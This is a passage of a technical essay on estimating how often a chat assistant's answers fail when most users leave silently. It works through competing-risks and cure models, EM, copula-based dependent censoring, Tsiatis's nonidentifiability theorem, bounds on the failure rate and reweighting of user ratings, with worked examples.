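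The limit also follows from a simple division. The model sets the complaint rate equal to pr, so p must be 0.02/0.20 = 0.10, and b takes whatever value fits the exits. If 50,000 users had left silently instead of 38,000, the estimated failure rate would still be 10%. When r comes from a pilot, the exits therefore have no effect on the estimate of p, and EM isn't needed to calculate it.

For the exits to matter, the pilot has to measure a and b. The silent-exit rate then gives

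p = (0.38 − b) / (a − b),

which is again 0.10 when a = 0.60 and b = 0.356. But this estimate is fragile because most silent exits follow good answers. If b were 0.34, p would be 15%, and if b were 0.37, p would be 4%. A pilot would have to measure the habits of satisfied users to within a fraction of a percentage point. The exits are more useful if the pilot measures r as well. The complaints and the exits then give two separate estimates of p, and a large gap between them would reveal that something in the model is wrong.

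The meaning of p also depends on how the pilot identifies failures. If users report whether the answer helped, p is the rate of failures they noticed. If the answers themselves are checked, p also includes unnoticed failures like Anna's.

### Two kinds of exit over a longer conversation

A user can end a conversation at any turn, either because they are satisfied or because they are fed up. Statisticians call this competing risks, a setting in which several causes can end an observation and only the first to occur is seen. When a user leaves silently, the log records the turn at which they left but not the cause.

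Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they know a patient's date of death but not the cause. *Analysis of competing risks survival data when some failure types are missing* (Goetghebeur and Ryan, 1995) weights each such patient by the probability that the cause of interest was responsible. *Missing cause of death information in the analysis of survival data* (1996) tested this method on a Hodgkin's disease trial by hiding causes of death in several patterns. The method gave less biased results than the alternatives.

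Craiu and Duchesne use EM for the whole problem, and their version adapts easily to chats. Let λF(t) be the probability that a user who reaches turn t leaves there in frustration, and λS(t) the probability that the user leaves there satisfied. Let mF be the share of frustrated leavers who go silently and not with a complaint, and mS the share of satisfied leavers who go silently and not with a word of thanks. The E-step counts a silent exit at turn t as frustrated with weight

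w(t) = λF(t)mF / [λF(t)mF + λS(t)mS].

The M-step updates λF(t) by dividing the expected number of frustrated exits at turn t by the number of conversations that reached that turn. It estimates mF as the expected number of silent frustrated exits divided by all frustrated exits. It estimates the parameters for satisfied exits in the same way.

The weight now allows frustrated and satisfied users to fall silent at different rates, whereas the published queue formula treats the rates as equal. Craiu and Duchesne call equal rates the symmetry assumption and show how to test it. They apply the test to 10,000 hard drives, of which 172 failed within four years. For many of these failures, engineers could only narrow the cause down to two or three possibilities. The test rejected symmetry at the 5% level.

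The model also doesn't require patience to be independent of the time it takes to get a good answer, because it describes which kind of exit happened at each turn, not when a satisfied user would have given up if they had stayed. Sanyal (2026) explains in *Competing-Risk Cure Models*, a review of 26 related models, that a model of observed times and causes doesn't by itself determine how the unobserved times are related. *Inference for the dependent competing risks model with masked causes of failure* presents an EM method that allows the risks to depend on each other. So having one person decide both when to stop and when to give up doesn't prevent us from counting frustrated exits, provided something else in the data separates the two kinds of exit.

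### Separating the exits by their timing

One thing that could separate them is a difference in timing. Suppose a log shows the following exits, as percentages of the users who reach each turn:

| Turn | Leave with a complaint | Leave with thanks | Leave silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

Let A be the number of silent frustrated exits for each exit with a complaint, and B the number of silent satisfied exits for each exit with thanks. If A and B are the same at both turns, then

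2A + B = 17

A + 2B = 22,

so A = 4 and B = 9. Frustrated users account for 8 of the 17 percentage points of silent exits at turn 1, but only 4 of the 22 at turn 5. The log alone has been enough to divide the silent exits.

This works only because complaints become rarer between the two turns while thanks become more common. If turn 5 had shown 1% complaints and 0.5% thanks, the ratio would have matched turn 1, and 8.5% would have left silently. The second equation would then be half of the first and add no information. Craiu and Duchesne call this proportional hazards, where the two risks rise and fall together. In that case, without follow-up checks on any of the hidden causes, the parameters are not identifiable, and EM stops somewhere on a ridge, as it did with complaints alone.

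Even when the hazards are not proportional, the data may provide little information. Craiu and Duchesne report that the EM algorithm then needs thousands of cycles if nobody has checked any hidden causes. In simulations where about 30% of the hidden causes had been checked, it usually needed fewer than 20 cycles.

Frustrated and satisfied exits quite plausibly follow different patterns over a conversation. In the hard-drive data, the estimated risk from one cause rose about twelvefold over four years while the risk from another fell by more than a third. The assumption that A and B stay constant is harder to defend, because users who have already objected twice may not bother a third time. Suppose that 10% of the users who reach turn 5 leave in frustration, and that 90% of those who do leave silently, compared with 80% at turn 1. With satisfied users unchanged, silent exits at turn 5 come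 to 27%. The same equations still fit perfectly, but they now give A = 2.3 and B = 12.3, which puts frustrated exits at turn 5 at 3.3% instead of the true 10%.

With more turns than unknowns, an analyst could test whether A and B are constant. Craiu and Duchesne ran the corresponding test on the hard drives and found no evidence of a change over time. Their result gives little reason to expect the same for chatbots, because users can get tired of complaining and hard drives have no equivalent.

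### Users who would never leave in frustration

Some users would never leave in frustration, however long the conversation lasted, perhaps because the assistant handles their kind of task well. The queue model cannot represent these users because every customer in it has limited patience.

A mixture cure model adds a group for whom the event never happens. The name comes from medicine, where the group consists of patients whose disease will not return. Let π be the share of users who would eventually leave in frustration if nothing else ended the conversation, and S(t) the share of those users who have not yet done so after turn t. The share of all users who have not left in frustration is then

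(1 − π) + πS(t).

Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, fit a model of this kind with EM. It builds on Farewell's 1982 model, which used one regression for whether the event would ever happen and another for when. For a patient whose disease has not returned by time t, the E-step computes the probability that it still could:

w = πS(t) / [1 − π + πS(t)].

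If 30% of chat users would eventually leave in frustration and half of them do so by turn 5, a user who remains after turn 5 has a probability of 0.15/0.85 = 0.18 of being in that group. If 90% of the group have left by turn 10, the probability for a user who remains falls to 0.03/0.73 = 0.04. The M-step uses these probabilities as weights in both regressions, so a patient or user can count as a fraction of one.

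The cured share can be estimated only if observation continues well after the events have stopped. Sy and Taylor had good reason to think they had followed their 672 tonsil cancer patients long enough. The survival curve was nearly flat after three years and the last recurrence came at 8.2 years, while some patients were followed for up to 14.5 years. The flat curve also had a biological explanation, since radiation that kills every cancer cell cures the patient. Sy and Taylor still recommend classifying everyone who remains disease-free after the last observed recurrence as cured, because the estimates can otherwise be unstable.

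The case for such a model is much weaker for chats. Many conversations end after a single request, as in the Google study. The few that last 20 turns probably involve unusual users or tasks, and chats have no equivalent of tumour biology to explain why frustration should stop after a particular turn. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, warn that when events are still occurring as observation ends, it is hard to distinguish people who are immune from those whose event has yet to come. They also knew of no rigorous study of how much follow-up is enough when there are competing risks, as there are in a chat.

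A statistical model of chat exits would need to handle both users who would never leave for one reason but could leave for another, and exits whose cause is hidden. Only two of the 26 models in Sanyal's review handle both. One of them assumes that every cause is equally likely to be hidden. For chats, this would mean that frustrated and satisfied users are equally likely to leave silently.

The cure model also brings back the problem that the same user makes both decisions. To estimate π, an analyst has to say what would have happened if satisfied users had stayed, and their patience may be related to how quickly they got what they wanted. *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models with covariates* (Delhelle, El Ghouch and Van Keilegom, 2026) addresses this with a copula, a function that combines two distributions into a joint one and describes the dependence between them. The data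 can determine the strength of the dependence only because the model assumes particular shapes for the distributions and the copula.

In most of the ten scenarios that Delhelle and colleagues simulated, the estimates were close to the truth. Choosing the wrong copula, which happened in over 40% of runs in a separate test, did little harm to the estimated timing of events. But in the scenario where the strength of the dependence varied between individuals, the model estimated on average that about 54% of a group would ever have the event, when the true share was 68%. The model was correctly specified, and in theory unlimited data would have given the right answer. Delhelle and colleagues suggest the error arose because too few people had the event before dropping out, since dropouts made up 71% of the sample. They also knew whether each observation had ended in the event or in dropout, which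 a chat log doesn't show for silent exits.

Even a perfect estimate of π would not be a failure rate, because a patient user may put up with ten bad answers and never leave in frustration, while an impatient one leaves after the first.

### Comparing groups with different failure rates

Another way to separate the exits is to find a covariate that affects how often users are frustrated but not how soon satisfied users leave. Suppose a provider switches to a smaller, less accurate model during busy hours, which account for half the conversations in the example log. With the larger model, 1% of users complain and 36.8% leave silently. With the smaller one, 3% complain and 39.2% leave silently.

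Each additional complaint comes with 1.2 more silent exits. Extending the line back to zero complaints gives a silent-exit rate of about 35.6%, which estimates b without a pilot. This estimate is valid only if r, a and b are the same for both models.

The comparison narrows the range of p but still doesn't determine it. The slope of the line gives (a − b)/r, and r + a cannot exceed 1, so r can be at most about 0.29. Since 2% of users complain overall, the failure rate must be at least 7%. Including silent exits therefore raises the lower bound from the 2% given by complaints alone.

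The weak point is the assumption that satisfied users behave the same way at all hours. If they leave three percentage points more often in busy hours because they are in a hurry, the calculated lower bound rises to nearly 11%, above the true rate of 10%. Comparing topics instead of hours would be less reliable, since someone who wants a recipe and someone debugging a program have different reasons to continue after a good answer. The assumption is most credible when users are randomly assigned to models.

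### Return visits

A provider that can recognise returning users could also check how many come back. Suppose 60% of users return within a week after leaving satisfied, but only 40% after leaving because of a failure. If 56.8% of the 38,000 silent leavers return within a week, the share who left because of a failure is (60 − 56.8)/(60 − 40), or about 16%. That is about 6,000 users, the same as the earlier estimate.

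But the log shows only the overall return rate, so this approach adds one known number and two unknown ones. The estimate is also sensitive to error. If satisfied users actually come back 58% of the time, it falls from 6,000 failed exits to about 2,500.

Other evidence suggests that returning is a poor sign of success. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates sent or received between December 2022 and January 2024. Signs of frustration, revised prompts and requests for clarification predicted that a student would stop using ChatGPT, as the method requires. But the strongest predictor of a return the following week was an apology from ChatGPT, which usually means something had gone wrong. The sample is small, the models are old and the result is only a correlation. Even so, it suggests that whether a user returns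 depends partly on how the assistant handled the failure, so a single return rate for all failures would be misleading.

### Checking some of the silent exits

The most believable source of identification is a sample of silent exits for which someone has found out what happened. Flehinger, Reiser and Yashchin, in *Survival with competing risks and masked causes of failures*, use definitive diagnoses, such as autopsies, for a small sample of cases with a hidden cause. They need these diagnoses to separate the causes because their model assumes proportional hazards, which makes the timing of events insufficient on its own.

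Suppose a provider checks 500 randomly chosen silent exits and finds that 79 followed a failure. That is about 16%, or 6,000 of the 38,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4,800 to 7,200. The provider doesn't need a model of exits to estimate this total, though one could still help break it down by turn or topic, or extend it to later months. To estimate the overall failure rate, the provider would also need to check users who continued without complaint.

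In Craiu and Duchesne's method, the choice of which exits to check can depend on anything in the log, such as the turn or the topic, but must not depend on the hidden cause. It easily can if the labels come from users who agree to answer a question.

*Robustness intervals for competing risks analysis with causes of failure missing* (Bakoyannis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely parallel problem in HIV care programmes in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. Patients who die outside the programme often appear in its records as lost to follow-up, much as a failed chat appears as an ordinary exit. Staff trace missing patients in the community, but those they cannot find may be more likely to have died than those they find. The data cannot show how much the odds of death differ between the two groups, so the researchers repeat the analysis under different assumptions about that difference.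 Their main findings about which patients were at greater risk held across a wide range of assumptions.

A provider might get a similarly robust answer about which of two assistants fails more often. An estimate of the failure rate itself is more sensitive to differences between users who answer a survey and those who don't. If 16% of the silent leavers who answer report a failure, and the odds of failure are twice as high among those who ignore the survey, then 28% of those who ignore it had a failure.

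## The case that logs alone cannot determine the failure rate

Asking users what happened adds information that the log does not contain. Many statisticians would say that estimating the failure rate always requires information from outside the log, because even unlimited logs cannot establish how leaving is related to failure. In their view, an analyst must either assume the relationship or report a range of answers. Their argument rests on a 1975 theorem about causes of death.

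### How leaving becomes informative

The censoring in a chat log can be informative either because a bad answer drives the user away or because a hidden common cause affects both when failures happen and when people leave. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) gives the example of a cancer study without data on tumour grade. Patients with advanced tumours relapse sooner and drop out sooner, so the patients who remain look healthier than the original group. Reweighting the remaining patients cannot correct for a grade that nobody recorded. In a chat log, the difficulty of the user's task could have the same effect.

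The bias could go in either direction. People with hard tasks may both run into failures early and give up early. But if people with easy tasks finish quickly, the hard tasks stay in the log. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, calculated the effect of both patterns in a population of five equal groups with different death rates. When true survival is 20%, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 31% if high-risk groups also leave sooner, and 9% if they leave later.

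Slud and Rubinstein found errors this large only when censoring was heavy and closely tied to risk. In data on 167 men from a prostate cancer study, adjusting for eight measured characteristics changed the survival curve by at most 0.006. This is somewhat reassuring for medical studies, but chat logs are more likely to meet both conditions for a large error. In the running example, 98% of conversations contain no complaint, and a bad answer is an obvious reason to leave.

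### Tsiatis's theorem

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that, without further assumptions, we cannot determine how strong the dependence is from data of the kind in the log.

Each user has two hypothetical leaving times. T is when they would leave in frustration if nothing else ended the conversation, and C is when they would leave for any other reason if they never became frustrated. The conversation ends at whichever comes first, so nobody observes both. If the log at least recorded the reason for every exit, unlimited data would determine two curves, which Tsiatis calls the crude survival functions. Q₁(t) is the probability that a user is still present at time t and eventually leaves in frustration, and Q₂(t) is the probability that a user is still present at time t and eventually leaves for another reason. The analyst wants the net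 survival function, P(T > t), which is the share of users who would still be present at time t if frustration were the only reason to leave.

Tsiatis showed that for any pair of crude functions, there is a model with independent T and C that produces exactly the same pair. The proof constructs that model. If T and C were independent, the rate at which users leave in frustration would equal the share still present multiplied by the hazard of frustration, h₁(t):

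−Q₁′(t) = h₁(t) × [Q₁(t) + Q₂(t)],

where Q₁′ is the slope of Q₁. Rearranging gives

h₁(t) = −Q₁′(t) / [Q₁(t) + Q₂(t)].

The right side of the formula can be calculated from the data, so the formula always produces a hazard. The same calculation gives a hazard h₂ for other exits. A model in which T and C are independent and have these hazards reproduces all the observed exits of both kinds, however strongly T and C actually depended on each other.

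The independent model can be badly wrong about T despite this perfect fit. In Tsiatis's numerical example, the probability that both times exceed t₁ and t₂ is exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂), where δ sets the strength of the dependence. For any δ, the true net survival for the first risk is exp(−0.1t), or 61% at t = 5. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate exp(−0.1t − δt²/2) from the same data. At t = 5, this is 47% if δ is 0.02 and 17% if δ is 0.1.

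The theorem shows that a model assuming independence can always match the observed deaths, so a match is no evidence for independence. Tsiatis noted that researchers often assume independence and take such a match as a good sign.

An analyst could still count frustrated exits if the log recorded why each user left, because the theorem concerns only what would have happened to users who left for other reasons had they stayed.

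### Chat logs do not give the reason

Logs don't record why a user left silently, so a chat provider has less information than Tsiatis's analyst. *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* (Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos, 2020) describes two basic quantities that are normally identifiable from competing-risks data: the cause-specific hazard (the rate at which people still under observation have an event of a given kind) and the cumulative incidence (the share who have had that kind of event by a given time). Identifying either one requires the cause of each event or a defensible way to fill in missing causes.

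In the earlier example of a longer conversation, 2% of users left with a complaint at turn 1, 1% left with thanks and 17% left silently. The share who left in frustration at that turn could be anything from 2% to 19%. An analyst could count any share of the silent exits as frustrated, vary that share from turn to turn, and still match the log exactly. The method in the previous section could divide the silent exits only because it assumed that the ratio of silent to complaining exits stayed constant.

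The problem is easiest to see when each conversation has one answer. Here p is the failure rate, r is the reporting rate, a is the probability of a silent exit after a failure, and b is the probability of a silent exit after a good answer. Two very different assistants could produce the same log of 100,000 conversations. In World A, p = 0.10, r = 0.20, a = 0.60 and b = 0.356. In World B, p = 0.40, r = 0.05, a = 0.60 and b = 0.233.

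| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures followed by a complaint | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures followed by a silent exit | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Failures after which the user continued | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Good answers followed by a silent exit | 32,000 | 14,000 |
| Good answers after which the user continued | 58,000 | 46,000 |

Both worlds have 2,000 complaints, 38,000 silent exits and 60,000 users who continue without complaint. World B has four times as many failures, but its users are a quarter as likely to complain about each one, and its satisfied users are more likely to stay. A million more conversations from either world would have the same percentages, apart from chance variation.

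If a is fixed at 0.60, any failure rate from 5% to 63% fits the log for some choice of r and b. If a can also vary, the range is 2% to 100%.

### EM on a flat likelihood

The previous section fixed r and a at values from an imaginary pilot study, and EM moved from a starting guess of 30% failures to an estimate of 10%. Suppose the analyst has no pilot study and uses EM to estimate all four parameters, again starting from p = 0.30, r = 0.20, a = 0.60 and b = 0.25. The first E-step again gives an estimate of about 27,420 failures. The M-step then sets p = 0.274, r = 0.073, a = 0.703 and b = 0.258.

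EM stops there because the new values reproduce all three counts exactly. It has reached a ridge, as in the earlier example with complaints alone. If EM starts instead from p = 0.10, r = 0.20, a = 0.40 and b = 0.40, it stops after one cycle at p = 0.099. In each case the estimated failure rate is close to the analyst's initial guess.

The estimate could have a small standard error even if the logs cannot determine the failure rate. The bootstrap, a common way to calculate a standard error, refits the model to many resampled copies of the data. If every refit began from the first starting point, the estimates would cluster around 27.4% with a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. Each refit would apply the same starting weights to almost the same counts, so the bootstrap would measure variation in the counts but not uncertainty about the weights. Calculating the standard error from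 the curvature of the likelihood would expose the problem, because the likelihood is completely flat in some directions and the calculation fails.

Assuming a fixed reporting rate, r, gives a single estimate of the failure rate but can create false confidence in it. An analyst who takes r to be exactly 0.20 would report a failure rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9.6% to 10.4%. One who takes r to be 0.05 would report 40%, with an interval of roughly 38% to 42%. Ten times as much data would narrow both intervals but leave them centred on 10% and 40%.

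A provider can at least detect a flat likelihood by running EM from widely different starting points. If the runs reach the same likelihood with different failure rates, the data do not determine the rate.

### Assuming how the two times are related

Statisticians have several replies to Tsiatis. One is to assume a copula for the relationship between T and C. Kendall's tau is a common measure of this relationship. For two users picked at random, tau is the probability that the one with the earlier T also has the earlier C, minus the probability that the orders are opposite. It is 0 if the times are independent and 1 if the orders always agree.

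In 1995, Zheng and Klein generalised the Kaplan–Meier curve to dependent times with a known copula. Zheng and Klein (1996), in *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks*, showed that knowing the copula is enough for competing-risks data to identify the net survival function. For a large class of copulas, the estimator has a simple formula, which Lillelund and colleagues give as

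S(t) = φ⁻¹( sum over u ≤ t of [φ((n(u) − d(u))/N) − φ(n(u)/N)] ).

Here n(u) and d(u) are the same counts as in the Kaplan–Meier formula, N is the total number of conversations, and φ is a function that represents the copula. If φ(x) = −log x, the times are independent and the formula becomes the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

The five conversations used earlier to explain that estimate show how much the choice matters. One failed at turn 2, one failed at turn 4, and two stopped early without a visible failure. For the Clayton copula, φ(x) = (x^(−θ) − 1)/θ and tau is θ/(θ + 2), so tau is 0.5 when θ = 2. With that θ, the two failures add 0.281 and 1.736 to the sum, and S(8) = (1 + 2 × 2.017)^(−1/2) = 0.45.

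| Assumed Kendall's tau | Estimated chance of no failure by turn 8 | Estimated share that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Kaplan–Meier) | 0.53 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 60% |

This approach gives a single curve without assuming the shapes of the two distributions. But the analyst must supply the entire dependence, including its strength, because the data do not show it.

A rough guess at the dependence may still be better than ignoring it. Lillelund and colleagues used the estimator to score survival predictions in simulations where they knew the true event times. Their score was less sensitive to dependent censoring than the score from the usual weighting method, which assumes independence, even when they chose the wrong copula or strength. But the error was not always smallest at the true tau, so they do not take these tests as evidence that the method can recover tau.

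For chats, the formula also needs d(u), the number of failures at each turn. The formula can correct for what would have happened after a user left, but it cannot show whether a silent exit was itself a failure.

### Estimating the dependence from the shape of the curves

A more ambitious reply is to estimate tau along with everything else. Zhang, Jung and Nam (2026), in *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter*, point out that Tsiatis allowed the distributions of T and C to have any shape. The theorem does not rule out identification if the analyst restricts those distributions to particular families.

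*Dependent censoring based on copulas* (Czado and Van Keilegom, 2021) proves that this works for many common combinations of curves and copulas. The proof uses very early or very late times. Near time zero, for instance, almost nobody has left for another reason, so under suitable conditions the observed frustration times follow the true distribution of T. If T follows a log-normal curve, its behaviour near zero determines the whole curve. The same argument gives the curve for C. Once both curves are known, the overall pattern of exits determines the dependence.

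Identification therefore depends on extending an assumed curve well beyond the times when the data show it directly. This is especially a problem for chats because the proof assumes continuous time, and a conversation measured in turns has nothing between its start and turn 1. An analyst could measure time in seconds instead, but the seconds before a user leaves partly reflect how fast that user reads.

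Czado and Van Keilegom applied the method to 1,549 Black patients with localised pancreatic cancer, of whom 777 died of the disease. They treated the other 772 as censored. They fitted several copulas, each with log-normal and Weibull curves, two standard shapes for survival times. The published parameters also imply the median survival times below.

| Assumed copula | Tau, log-normal | Median survival (months) | Tau, Weibull | Median survival (months) |
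|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 26 | 0 | 30 |
| Clayton | 0.12 | 24 | 0.00 | 30 |
| Frank | 0.80 | 14 | 0.30 | 25 |
| Gumbel | 0.97 | 11 | 0.98 | 13 |
| Gaussian | 0.99 | 11 | 0.99 | 13 |

Estimates from the same patients range from 0.00 to 0.99 for tau and from 11 to 30 months for median survival, depending on the assumed family. Most of the standard errors for tau are 0.03 or less, so they reflect little of this variation.

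Czado and Van Keilegom prefer the log-normal model with the Gumbel copula because it fits best. Its log-likelihood is about 118 higher than that of the log-normal model with independent times, which is a very large difference. It favours strong dependence only if the times are log-normal, because by Tsiatis's theorem, some model with independent times that are not log-normal fits exactly as well as the Gumbel model.

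Even a correct model can give a biased estimate of tau. Czado and Van Keilegom simulated data with a Frank copula. They had proved that the model is identifiable when this copula is combined with any of the curves they considered. When the true tau was 0.2, the average estimate was 0.35 with 200 observations and 0.33 with 1,000. The estimated curves for T and C were much more accurate, and the method worked well when dependence was stronger.

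Zhang and colleagues try to make the estimate more stable by matching summary statistics instead of maximising the likelihood. They use the share of observed events and the means and variances of the log event times and log censoring times. To decide which of four ranges contains the correlation, they take the most common result across resampled data sets. This may help with the numerical instability, but in the log-normal case it uses five statistics to estimate five parameters, so no statistic is left to test whether the assumed shapes are right.

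*Dependent Censoring Based on Geometric Optimization* (Fradi, Helali and Bousselmi, 2026) avoids choosing a standard curve. It lets one shock cause both the event and the censoring, and approximates the unknown distributions with a limited number of polynomial terms. This leaves a finite number of parameters, so an analyst would need to check how much the answer changes when more terms are added.

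### What covariates and cure models add

Measured characteristics (covariates) can also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which covariates make Tsiatis's result no longer apply to two standard kinds of regression model. *The Identifiability of Dependent Competing Risks Models Induced by Bivariate Frailty Models*, by Wang, Chandra and colleagues, uses a more restrictive model, in which unmeasured traits make some people more prone to each event, but needs only a covariate with a few possible values. Under its conditions, EM estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows, which supports the view that EM itself is not the problem.

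For a chat provider, the covariate might be the topic or the assistant's version. The analyst would have to assume that the covariate changes the risks as the regression specifies and does not change how the risks depend on each other. That assumption is doubtful for topics, which also affect why users stay.

*Copula based dependent censoring in cure models* (Delhelle and Van Keilegom, 2024) extends the copula approach to cure models, which allow for people who would never have the event. It gives conditions that identify both the dependence and the share of such people. The proof requires a latest possible time for everyone else's event. A later version with covariates, by Delhelle and colleagues, removes this requirement for several common distributions. With Weibull curves, for example, a continuous covariate can replace it under a mild extra condition. The later version also separates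 people who drop out from those still under observation when the study ends. A provider could likewise treat conversations that reach a fixed message limit differently from those that users chose to end.

These models still depend on assumed curves, and the data may give the false impression that some users would never become frustrated. *No cure for cure models* makes this criticism of medical studies and gives an example where a survival curve appears to level off, and passes formal tests for doing so, although nobody is cured.

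### Reporting a range

A more cautious approach is to make fewer assumptions and accept a range. Suppose that by turn 5, 10% of users have left in frustration, 40% have left for other reasons and 50% remain, and that the provider knows why each user left. The provider wants to estimate what share of users would not yet have become frustrated if nobody had left for other reasons.

The answer is 90% if none of the 40% would have become frustrated by turn 5, and 50% if all of them would have. Peterson derived these bounds in 1976, and *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) describes them as the best that the observed data alone can give. They apply to each time separately. *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* (Bedford and Meilijson) notes that they are not sharp for the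 curve as a whole, so some curves that stay between them are still impossible.

Assuming independence gives a single value within this range. If frustration accounts for one in five exits at every turn, the formula from Tsiatis's proof gives 0.50^(1/5), or about 87%. That is close to the upper limit, and it is too high if the people who left for other reasons were at higher risk of frustration than those who stayed.

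Slud and Rubinstein narrow the range with a weaker assumption. Let ρ be the hazard of frustration that users who left for another reason would have faced had they stayed, divided by the hazard among users still there. If ρ = 1, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is correct. Letting ρ range from zero to infinity gives Peterson's limits.

| Assumed ρ | Share not yet frustrated at turn 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
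| 0.5 | 88% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 10 | 70% |
| Infinite | 50% |

If the analyst is confident that ρ lies between 0.5 and 2, the range shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 4. The improvement was smaller but still useful in Slud and Rubinstein's prostate cancer data, where Peterson's limits for survival at 51 months were 17% and 43%, and assuming ρ is between 0.5 and 2 narrowed them to 26% and 36%.

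A factor of two is too narrow for silent exits, though it may be reasonable for patients who die of related diseases. When a bad answer makes a user leave without complaining, the frustration and the exit happen at the same moment, so no moderate value of ρ describes that user.

Gueye, Helali and Wade (2026), in *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring*, study models in which one shock can cause the event and the censoring at the same time. Their data record such ties as events, whereas a chat log records them as ordinary exits. With event and censoring swapped, their result implies that the share of users not yet frustrated lies between the share still present and the Kaplan–Meier estimate. If the 40% in the example left silently, that share is 50% if every silent exit followed a bad answer, 87% if none did, and otherwise somewhere in between.

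Gueye and colleagues also consider a stronger assumption, max-stability, which in their dependent models makes the two risks rise and fall together. This assumption does not narrow this range, and they prove that no other statistic from the same records can. Recording ties separately would remove the ambiguity. For a chat provider, this would mean finding out which silent exits followed a failure.

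Ranges can be more informative about differences between groups than about the rate in any one group. Willems and colleagues combine Peterson's limits across people with different characteristics to bound the effect of each characteristic. They make no assumptions about the censoring, but they assume a particular formula linking the characteristics to the probability of the event. In a simulation with 2,000 people, independent censoring and a true effect of 1, the average interval ran from 0.51 to 1.29 when about 30% of observations were censored. When 65% were censored, it ran from −0.05 to 2.14, and the interval usually included zero. This is discouraging for chats because known failures are so rare.

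### A range for the running example

For the log of 100,000 conversations, the failure rate is p = 0.02/r, so a range for the reporting rate r gives a range for p.

| Assumed reporting rate | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% |

A provider that knows only that users report between 5% and 20% of failures should therefore say that between 10% and 40% of answers fail. Someone with good evidence about who gives feedback could treat some values in that range as more likely than others.

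Assumptions about exits can raise the lower limit on the failure rate. If users leave silently at least as often after a failure as after a good answer, then a must be at least 0.38, the overall rate of silent exits. Since r + a cannot exceed 1, r is at most 0.62 and the failure rate is at least 3.2%. If silent exits are at least twice as common after failures, the minimum rises to 6.9%. Neither assumption sets an upper limit, because almost every failure could still go unreported. To rule out a very high failure rate, we need evidence that users report some minimum share of failures.

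Comparing two versions of an assistant may require less information. Suppose a new version raises the complaint rate from 2% to 3%. If users report the same share of failures with both versions, the failure rate has risen by half, whatever that share is. If instead each version's reporting rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the failure rate could be 10% to 40% for the old version and 15% to 60% for the new one, so the new version could even have the lower rate. Equal reporting is more plausible if the provider randomly assigns users to versions and keeps the feedback buttons the same, but the assumption still fails if one version's mistakes are easier to notice.

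## The case for correcting the complaints people do send

The range in the running example is wide because nobody knows what share of failures users report. Some researchers therefore leave exits aside and model the feedback itself. A thumbs-down is a much clearer signal than a closed window. Most assistants also have a thumbs-up button, so some satisfied users give feedback too. If we knew how much more readily people rate a bad answer than a good one, we could correct the ratings for the difference. The corrected estimate would still cover only failures that users noticed.

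### Weighting the ratings that arrive

Survey statisticians have two standard corrections for a sample that doesn't resemble the population. Inverse-probability weighting weights each response by 1 divided by the probability of getting it, so if users rate 1% of answers about cooking, each of those ratings stands for 100 answers. Post-stratification divides the population into groups, estimates the rate within each one, and averages those rates, weighted by the groups' true sizes.

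Suppose a log has 50,000 coding answers, of which 20% failed, and 50,000 cooking answers, of which 10% failed. The true failure rate is 15%. Users rate 6% of coding answers and 1% of cooking answers, regardless of quality. Of the resulting 3,500 ratings, 650 (18.6%) are thumbs-down, which overstates the failure rate because most ratings concern coding. Weighting counts each coding rating as about 16.7 answers and each cooking rating as 100, which gives 15%. Post-stratification averages the two topics' rates, 20% and 10%, and also gives 15%. When the analyst estimates the probability of a rating separately for each topic, the two methods are the same calculation.

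Now suppose dissatisfied users rate four times as often as satisfied ones. Users rate 16% of failures and 4% of good answers in coding, and 4% of failures and 1% of good answers in cooking.

| | Coding | Cooking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 1,600 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Thumbs-up | 1,600 | 450 | 2,050 |
| Thumbs-down as a share of ratings | 50% | 31% | 47% |
| True failure rate | 20% | 10% | 15% |

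Both methods now give 40%. They correct for the excess of coding ratings, but most of the error comes from failures being overrepresented within each topic. Weighting would still work if the weights depended on the outcome, since 1,600/0.16 + 200/0.04 = 15,000 failures. But an analyst can't calculate those weights without knowing how often users rate failures.

Finer groups help only if they separate good answers from bad ones. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) let the probability of a rating depend on the rater's characteristics and on the text of the prompt and answer. They also train a model to predict each answer's rating. Their estimate is the average prediction over all answers, plus a weighted average of the prediction errors on the rated ones. It is called "doubly robust" because it is valid if either the weights or the predictions are good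 enough. In their simulations, it stayed reliable under stronger selection than methods that ignore who chose to rate did. But it still requires that, among similar raters and texts, the decision to rate is unrelated to the rating. This condition fails when, for example, someone clicks thumbs-down because the code crashed on their computer.

The same limit applies to surveys. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) corrects user-experience surveys with raking, a form of post-stratification that adjusts respondents' weights until the sample matches known totals for several characteristics. Respondents who match the user population on those characteristics may still be more or less satisfied than everyone else.

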